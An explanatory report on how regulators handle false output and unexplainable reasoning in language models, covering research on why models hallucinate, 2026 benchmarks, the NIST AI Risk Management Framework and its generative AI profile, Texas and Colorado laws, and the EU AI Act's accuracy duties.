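# How AI risk regulation addresses output reliability, hallucination and explainability

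## Why false output and hidden reasoning are hard to regulate

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to a request. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies build them into search engines, legal research tools, banking software and medical products. These models trouble regulators because they can state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and because nobody, including their makers, can fully explain why a model produced one output rather than another. Legislators and agencies have responded with voluntary frameworks, product safety law, data protection law and older banking and medical rules.

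Researchers use the term "hallucination" for fluent output that presents false or unsupported claims as true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "confabulation".

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this collection has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining rewards resemblance to the text, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as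 a true one.

Some kinds of error disappear with more training. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

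The paper turns this observation into a mathematical bound by comparing text generation with a simpler task, sorting statements as valid or invalid. Any text-generating model can do this crudely, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus two correction terms. One term is small when the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones, as with birthdays. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

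Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

This result is narrower than the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to models that have completed pretraining but not post-training, the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers. A program can also avoid error by abstention, or declining to answer when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

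Readers cannot reliably tell a false answer from a correct one by how it looks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming questions, including some about things that are impossible or do not exist. The largest models' fabrications came with version numbers, quotations from vendors' manuals and troubleshooting tables. Even among the three models that hallucinated least, only 29% of hallucinations carried a hedge or warning. For the two oldest models, the figure was 4%.

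### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's benchmarks discourage this. Developers use these standard sets of scored tasks to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right will average *p* points by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even when the answer is a birthday guessed at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

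If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score from answering of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 (the paper gives 2, which is an error) and 9 points when it is 0.9. A model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.6 points on average by answering under right-or-wrong marking. With the threshold at 0.75 it loses 0.6 on average, so abstaining, which scores zero, is the better policy.

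How much this matters for rankings is visible in OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, which measures how closely outputs match a reference taken as correct. A penalty of 0.05 points per mistake would reverse the order.

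Some independent evidence supports the idea that models answer when a guess might succeed. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to go wrong on the obscure ones, where a guess has some chance of being right. This result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument but does not prove it. They offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but do not train a model under the new marking scheme and show that it hallucinates less.

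### What the 2026 measurements measure

Some test-makers now penalise mistakes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests factual recall in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the Kalai scheme with *t* set to 0.5.

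Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. But the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right. By that formula, the same result comes to well over 50%, since about 12 of the remaining 21 percentage points were errors. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. The lowest published rates are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

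Fan and colleagues built a harder benchmark, HalluHard, which starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and continues each conversation for two more turns. Outside programming, models must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looks up and reads the source. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the study appeared in February but since superseded, had a failure rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

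For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test.

These numbers don't show that one company's model hallucinates a tenth as often as another's, because the tests use different tasks and measure different things. One measures the share of answers that were not right, while another measures errors in cited claims or whole programming responses. Access to web search also changes the result. Fan and colleagues note that, without search, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family hallucinated at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test built on well-documented topics. GPT-5-thinking's rate on HalluHard, also without search, was 64.8%. The software company Vectara tests whether a model's summary of a supplied article is consistent with that article. A rule that capped "the hallucination rate" at 5% would therefore mean very little unless it named the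 test.

HalluHard also shows how far retrieval helps, where the system searches the web or a document collection and writes its answer from what it finds. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%, and on legal cases its overall rate did not improve (33.5% without search, 35.6% with it). So search corrects citations more readily than it corrects what the model writes about them, and a real citation makes a false claim look better supported. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

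### False, uncheckable and contested output

Judging whether output is accurate requires a reference that everyone can accept. Such a reference exists for much of what language models write. If a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, for example, anyone can quickly show that it is wrong. A legal duty of accuracy works reasonably well in such cases.

Other output has a true answer that takes too long to find. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check HalluHard's automated judge by hand on about 120 claims from ten responses, because they first had to understand the cited papers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, so its faster measurements also contain some error. No company could check every answer from a popular chatbot as carefully as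 the students did. For output like this, a regulator can realistically demand a process, such as sampling, citations or human review of the riskiest answers, but has to accept that some falsehoods will get through.

Other questions have no agreed answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) counts as hallucination the "consensus illusion", in which a model presents one perspective on a disputed matter as if everyone shared it, though each sentence may pass a fact-check. The paper also counts flattery and oversimplification, and a regulator who adopted the whole list would have trouble saying what was *not* a hallucination. But even under a narrower definition, a rule that requires true output on a contested question has to give somebody the authority to settle it.

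Li and colleagues criticise regulators, including the British and Swedish data protection authorities, for relying on accuracy as the main remedy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users trust a more accurate system more and check it less, so its remaining errors do more harm. The argument is conceptual, and how much it should worry regulators depends on how quickly checking declines as models improve. Li and colleagues want other safeguards in addition to better accuracy, including ways for a system to express uncertainty.

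### Hidden workings and withheld information

People complain of "opaque" AI in two senses, and the remedies have little in common.

Developers do not fully understand how a model produces a particular output. They can inspect every parameter, but these are billions of numbers set by training, and no programmer wrote a line of code that amounts to "give this date". DeepSeek-V3's parameters are public, for example, yet no one can fully explain why the model gave Kalai's birthday as "15-06" on one attempt and "01-01" on another.

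Explainability is the ability to account for how a system reached an output. NIST uses "interpretability" to refer to what an output means for the user's purpose, while researchers use it for the study of a model's internal workings. A faithful explanation identifies what actually determined the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. Asking a chatbot for its reasons does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the reply is more generated text.

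In the other sense, the maker knows things that it does not publish, as with the 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the rate was first 4.2%, dropped to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself. Outsiders could not judge the matter. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document accompanying the model did not even state how many items the test contained.

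Keeping test questions private can be justified, because public questions can end up in training data, and the test then measures memory of the answers. Vectara keeps the articles for its leaderboard private. Artificial Analysis also withholds part of its question set, but it publishes a comparison of net scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. A law could require a company that advertises an error rate to publish at least this kind of comparison. However, a law cannot make a company disclose an understanding of its model that it does not have.

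### Rules graded by risk

Most regulators who deal with AI start from a risk-based approach, in which rules are stricter where more harm is possible. This suits the problem of error rather well, because the tolerable amount of error depends on the use. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) contrasts medical applications, which need high accuracy across population groups and sound confidence estimates, with leisure applications, which need neither to the same degree. The threshold *t* expresses this difference as a number. A quiz game might set it at 0.5, while a system that suggests drug doses might need 0.99, at which one mistake cancels out 99 correct answers.

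A language model can have many uses. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may answer both quiz questions and questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes it impractical to match penalties for wrong answers to real-world harm, since the penalties would vary with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating in the instructions how confident the model must be before it answers, so that users can make the same model more or less cautious.

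A model's confidence can help identify false output only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova reported in 2024 that large models' confidence is often similarly high for both. Standard methods for estimating uncertainty better run several separately trained copies of a model, typically five, or run one model between ten and fifty times, and treat disagreement among the results as a sign of uncertainty. The computation needed for each answer rises in proportion to the number of runs.

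Regulators must also decide whom to regulate. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system professionally. The provider of a general-purpose model can test it at length but cannot foresee every use. A deployer knows the use but usually cannot see how the model was built. The Act therefore sets duties for both systems and models. Its full technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which it identifies by use or product category. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, with more for those that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

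Neither level of duty ensures that a system will perform in use as it did in testing. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as required under stated conditions over a stated time, and a provider's test establishes it, at best, for the conditions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A hospital that builds the model into its records system still has to test it on the hospital's own records.

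## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, sell or use AI systems, and NIST cannot fine companies that ignore it. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that mostly develops measurements and technical standards, published the framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. About 240 organisations commented during the 18 months of drafting, as Desmond reported in *NIST Rolls Out AI Risk Management Framework*, and first reactions ranged from praise to scepticism. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers every sector and every use of AI.

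### Four functions and seven characteristics

The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation itself, including its policies, its suppliers and who is responsible for what. "Map" covers describing what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding how to respond to the results, including whether to go ahead with the system at all.

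The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each describing in a sentence or two an outcome the organisation should achieve. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The full list is in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a copy in a public archive of AI laws and policies. NIST states there that the list is not a checklist and that an organisation may pick the parts that suit its resources.

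NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should do its job dependably ("valid and reliable"), be safe, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and keep harmful bias under control. Its makers should be open about it and answerable for it, and people should be able to understand it ("explainable and interpretable"). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others, because a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy however well its makers explain it. The characteristics can conflict. For example, an organisation may have to give up some predictive accuracy for a model that people can interpret, and NIST leaves that choice to those who know the context.

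### How NIST defines reliable and explainable

NIST takes its definitions of validity and reliability from international standards. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A reliable system does what is required of it "without failure" over a set period and under set conditions. Both definitions depend on requirements that someone has to write first. For example, one wrong answer about a shop's returns policy is a failure if the shop requires its chatbot never to misstate the policy, but is within the specification if the shop requires 98% of answers to be right.

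NIST recommends that every accuracy figure come with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected use. OpenAI announced a 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra without giving the number of test items, which would fall short of this recommendation.

NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

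Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that she cannot return a sofa. A log of her question, the retrieved policy page and the reply would show what happened. An explanation would describe how the model produced that wording from the question and the page. The customer mostly needs an interpretation, namely that the shop does not take back made-to-order furniture after 14 days and that the reply is information she can dispute with staff.

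The distinction between "how" and "why" is hard to maintain for a language model. The 14-day rule is the true reason for the reply only if it determined the output, and checking that requires some knowledge of the mechanism. NIST suggests managing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the listener's role and knowledge. A shop could write that the model predicts one token after another, which is correct but applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives.

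Two subcategories turn these definitions into actions. Under Measure 2.5, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid ...", which requires more than a supplier's assurance. The organisation should also document how far the results hold outside the conditions in which it developed the technology. Under Measure 2.3, test conditions should resemble those of actual use.

Measure 2.9 begins "The AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and adds that people should interpret the model's output within its context. No organisation can fully meet the first part for a large language model if it is read literally, and NIST does not state how much explanation is enough. Under Measure 1.1, however, organisations should document the risks or characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. A company could therefore record that it cannot explain individual answers, and then launch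 its product.

### Confabulation as a named risk

NIST published the framework eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and some of its advice suits older kinds of AI better. The accuracy measures it mentions, such as false positive and false negative rates, are easier to apply to a system that sorts loan applications than to one that writes paragraphs. In July 2024 the agency therefore added a companion for generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) shares its main title with the 2023 document, so people usually call it the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework's general subcategories to a particular technology or setting.

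NIST names twelve risks in the profile, and the second is confabulation. It prefers this word partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes a human characteristic to a machine. Confabulation occurs when systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content". The term also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts the system's earlier output in the same context.

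The additions make the definition more useful for testing. A tester who sees a chatbot give a returns period of 30 days in one message and 14 in the next has found a confabulation without knowing which figure is right. A summary that departs from the supplied document also counts as one, even if nobody can check the added claim. On a literal reading, however, the word "confidently" excludes falsehoods that come with a clear warning, so a company could lower its count by adding warnings even if the model was wrong as often as before.

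The main harm NIST names is that people believe the false content, often because of its confident tone, and act on it or pass it on. Its example is a faulty summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. A system may also produce made-up reasoning or citations to support its answer, which NIST warns can further mislead people into trusting the answer. Made-up justifications are a problem for both reliability and explainability, because they are false statements about the world or about the model itself.

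The profile then sets out just over 200 suggested actions, each with a code. GV, MP, MS and MG stand for the four functions, and the numbers identify the subcategory and the action. NIST tags 18 of the actions with "confabulation". The tags are an unreliable guide, since the most obvious action, comparing the system's output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001), is tagged "information integrity" instead. Many other actions deal with content provenance, which means tracing where content came from. NIST's working group on generative AI covered only four topics (provenance, governance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents), and explanation was not one of them.

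### A customer chatbot under the profile

In a hypothetical example, the furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about delivery, returns and warranties. It rents a language model from a large developer and connects it to the shop's policy pages. The figures below are invented, but the codes and actions are NIST's.

The shop begins with GV-1.3-002, which suggests minimum performance thresholds as part of a "go/no-go" decision on release. The shop decides that at most 2% of all answers may be wrong, and at most 0.5% of answers about refunds and warranties, where a mistake can cost a customer hundreds of dollars. NIST supplies neither number. *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the framework, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its goals. It says organisations should follow any existing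 limits in law or in their industry and, where there are none, "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

Following MP-2.3-001, the staff write 1,000 questions whose answers they know from the policy pages, 200 of them about refunds and warranties. The chatbot gets 14 wrong, or 1.4%, none of them about refunds or warranties, so it seems to have passed on both counts.

The second result is weaker than it looks. A chatbot that gets 1% of such questions wrong, twice the shop's limit, still has about a 13% chance of answering 200 in a row correctly (0.99 to the power of 200 is about 0.13). To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 0.5%, the shop would need about 600 correct answers in a row, because a chatbot that is wrong exactly 0.5% of the time would do that only about one time in twenty. In the measure function, NIST asks for "associated measures of uncertainty" alongside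 test results but does not state how much uncertainty is acceptable. A shop could skip this calculation and still say its test follows the framework.

So the staff write 400 more questions on refunds and warranties, and the chatbot gets five of the 600 wrong. This error rate of 0.8% is above the limit.

Other actions cover how staff test the chatbot. MS-2.5-001 warns against drawing conclusions from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", so a dozen impressive conversations at a supplier's sales presentation are not enough evidence. NIST adds in an appendix that good results in exams designed for humans do not guarantee validity or reliability either. Under MS-2.5-003, staff open the sources that the chatbot cites and check that they support its claims. A working link is not enough because, as Fan and colleagues found, a real source may not support the claim.

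MS-2.9-001 suggests five explanation techniques, two of which the furniture shop can use quite easily. With counterfactual prompts, it changes one detail of a question, such as whether the customer bought the sofa in a sale, and sees whether the answer changes. With occlusion, it removes a paragraph from the policy page and asks again. If the answer about the warranty stays the same without the warranty paragraph, the model probably did not get it from there. Gradient-based attribution, which calculates how strongly each part of the input affects the output, needs access to the model's parameters, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The other two techniques, analysing embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents words) and building a simpler model that imitates the original, would each be a research project for the shop.

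These techniques can show that part of the input affected the output but not how the model used it, and NIST does not require them to show how.

Under Manage 1.1, the shop's next step is to decide whether to launch. It could send all questions about refunds and warranties to a person and let the chatbot handle the rest. It could improve the policy pages and test again. Or a manager could raise the limit for refunds and warranties from 0.5% to 1%, write down the reason and launch the next day. The framework allows all three, as long as the manager considers the new limit reasonable. Another shop could set its limits at 10% from the start and produce the same kind of paperwork.

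After the launch, MG-4.1-002 suggests monitoring the system, especially for confabulation, and MG-4.3-002 suggests keeping a record of reported errors, near-misses and harm. Even if the chatbot passed its tests, a 1.4% error rate across 40,000 answers a month would mean about 560 wrong ones, and real customers may well ask harder questions than the staff did. If the error rate moves outside the shop's limits, MG-3.2-009 suggests that the shop retrain the model or stop using it. The shop should also repeat its tests when the developer replaces the rented model with a newer version, because the earlier results describe a product it no longer uses.

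### How a voluntary text acquires legal weight

A company can turn NIST's suggestions into obligations by writing them into its contracts with AI suppliers. GV-6.1-004 recommends that these contracts specify quality standards, among other things, and GV-6.1-006 recommends clauses that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. GV-6.2-007 adds clauses that clearly assign liability when something goes wrong and require notice of serious incidents. If the furniture shop writes its 2% limit and its test method into the contract, a supplier who misses the limit is in breach, and the shop can claim any remedy the contract provides. The US government also uses contracts to set conditions for the language models it buys.

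Such a contract protects the shop, but the customer with the sofa is not a party to it and may never learn it exists. A small shop may also lack the bargaining power to get these clauses from one of the few companies that make leading models.

State law can also reward companies for following the framework. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation if it both discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The attorney general enforces the Act and can seek penalties, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

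The word "substantially" is vague. The profile consists of suggestions, many of which apply only to some organisations, and a court would have to decide how many of them a company may leave out. It would also have to decide whether a company that set a loose limit and kept to it has complied.

The Texas defence has limited relevance to hallucination because the Act mainly prohibits building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. It contains no general duty to give correct answers. A chatbot that accidentally misstates a warranty would more likely raise questions under consumer protection or contract law, where this defence does not apply. Following the framework could still help there as evidence of care. One practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* advised companies to align with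 it and "be ready to show regulators you've done your due diligence".

Colorado repealed such a provision before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework or a comparable one. The Act's start date was postponed to the end of June 2026, but the state repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

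The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people. The state published interim draft rules in October and promised that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a promise does not bind the state later. The Chamber asked for a formal chance to correct violations before enforcement. A defence written into law has the advantage that a company can rely on it in court even if the attorney general changes policy.

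Supervisors can also set their own expectations without mentioning a legal defence. The OCC (2026), which oversees national banks, has done this for examiners who review banks' use of AI.

### No thresholds, audits or penalties

Critics of voluntary frameworks object that a company can adopt one, say so publicly and change very little. The furniture shop could do this because NIST sets no maximum error rate, does not check the shop's tests and cannot punish it for ignoring the results.

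NIST replies that it designed the framework this way. *Appendix D*, which lists the framework's intended attributes, describes it as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", a catalogue to choose from rather than "one-size-fits-all requirements". The reply is persuasive on thresholds, because the tolerable error rate depends on the use and the measured rate depends on the test. NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. The 2024 profile adds that the available tests for generative AI may be inadequate or badly matched to actual use.

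But this argument does not justify letting a company keep its threshold secret. A rule could let every organisation choose its own limit and still require it to publish the limit, the test and the result, so that customers could compare one shop's 2% with another's 10%. NIST suggests in MG-4.2-001 that organisations publish reports on their systems' performance, but a company with a poor error rate has little reason to do so.

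GV-3.2-001 suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, so the critics are partly wrong about how the text treats audits. Measure 1.3 is less strict and allows a review by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. These experts can catch many mistakes, but they work for the same employer as the developers and may want the product to launch on time.

The lack of penalties is the part NIST can do least about, because Congress asked it for a voluntary framework. NIST concedes that using the framework "alone" will not give organisations the right incentives. Those have to come from customers, courts or regulators, so it would be unfair to judge the framework as a failed law. It provides a shared vocabulary and a list of sensible steps, which a contract or a statute can make binding. But neither Texas nor Colorado has attached the framework to a duty to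 avoid false output.

How organisations use the framework in practice matters more than what the text permits. Some have worked to make it usable. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the elements of the profile to entries in a private catalogue of security and privacy controls, so that a company already using the catalogue can see where the two overlap. A mapping like this makes adoption easier, but it is not evidence that adopters' chatbots make fewer mistakes. Testing that would require comparing error rates on the same test, either before and after adoption or between similar companies that did and did not adopt the framework.

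### The 2026 draft

NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework on 9 December 2026 under a new name, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework, or SI RMF. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the new name does not mean the framework now focuses on machines that surpass humans.

According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories. It is compatible with version 1.0, so organisations that already use the framework should not need to change much. The furniture shop could keep its test questions and its error log. NIST has added material on generative AI and on agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and has clarified who should do what. The draft also puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to gain the benefits of AI.

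gHale describes the revision as a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 and to more than three years of comments from users. The plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, among other subjects, from the framework. This touches the treatment of false output, although confabulation and misinformation are separate matters in the 2024 profile. NIST defines confabulation by what a system produces, and treats misinformation as false or misleading content that people spread, some of which begins as confabulation. A company can measure how often its chatbot misstates a warranty without taking any position on misinformation in public debate.

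The guidelines remain voluntary in the new version. NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027.

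## The EU AI Act's accuracy duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act will require companies that sell AI systems for certain sensitive purposes in the European Union to make them accurate. Unlike NIST's framework, the Act is binding, and authorities can fine a company that breaks it or order its system off the market. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

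The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's full technical requirements. Chatbots and some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no obligations on other systems. In its answers to common questions, the Commission cites an estimate from the drafting stage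 that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group.

Most hallucination therefore falls outside the accuracy duty. The furniture shop's chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system, but the Act does not require it to state the returns policy correctly.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding features that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved machinery to a part of the annex where most of the Act does not apply directly, and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into the machinery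 law.

The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A system has to match one of the listed uses, so being used by an employer is not enough by itself. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

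- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by job number.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document that decision, register the system and show the documents to authorities on request.

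The Commission had to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. According to the draft's chapter on general principles, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

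### What providers must do about errors

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of summaries that contain a false claim, and a threshold is the value the system has to meet. Because the provider must define both in advance, it could not relax the threshold for a test the system had already failed, but it could set a looser one and run a new test.

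The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word at least suggests that the threshold may be an error rate above zero, such as 1% of summaries. A stricter reading would also require the provider to state how confident it is that the true rate lies below the threshold.

The central duty, in Article 15(1), requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define accuracy or set a numerical threshold for it. Article 8 gives a little guidance by requiring providers to take into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". An error rate that is acceptable for a system launched in 2027 might therefore be too high for one launched in 2030. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but does not oblige any provider to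 use them.

Under Articles 13(3) and 15(3), the provider must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy metrics, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Where appropriate, the provider must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions go to the deployer, and these two articles give people affected by the system, such as a rejected job applicant, no right to see them.

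Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data and make later outputs worse.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, collecting and reviewing experience from actual use so that it can quickly correct problems. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III begin.

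### Who checks

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out its own "conformity assessment" to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments authorise to assess products, have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces.

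For Annex I products, the assessment follows the procedure in the law governing the product. This may involve a notified body, but the Omnibus clarifies that AI does not always make one compulsory. A manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it.

Public authorities mostly become involved after the system is on sale. A national market surveillance authority can require the provider to show that its system complies. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has this role when one company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. So the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that Google built on Gemini, whereas a national authority would supervise a tool that an independent company built on another company's model.

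### A system that ranks job applications

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, writes a summary of each one and ranks the applicants. The tool uses a language model that the company rents from a large developer. A hospital buys the tool to help it hire accountants. The software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. (The figures in this example are invented.)

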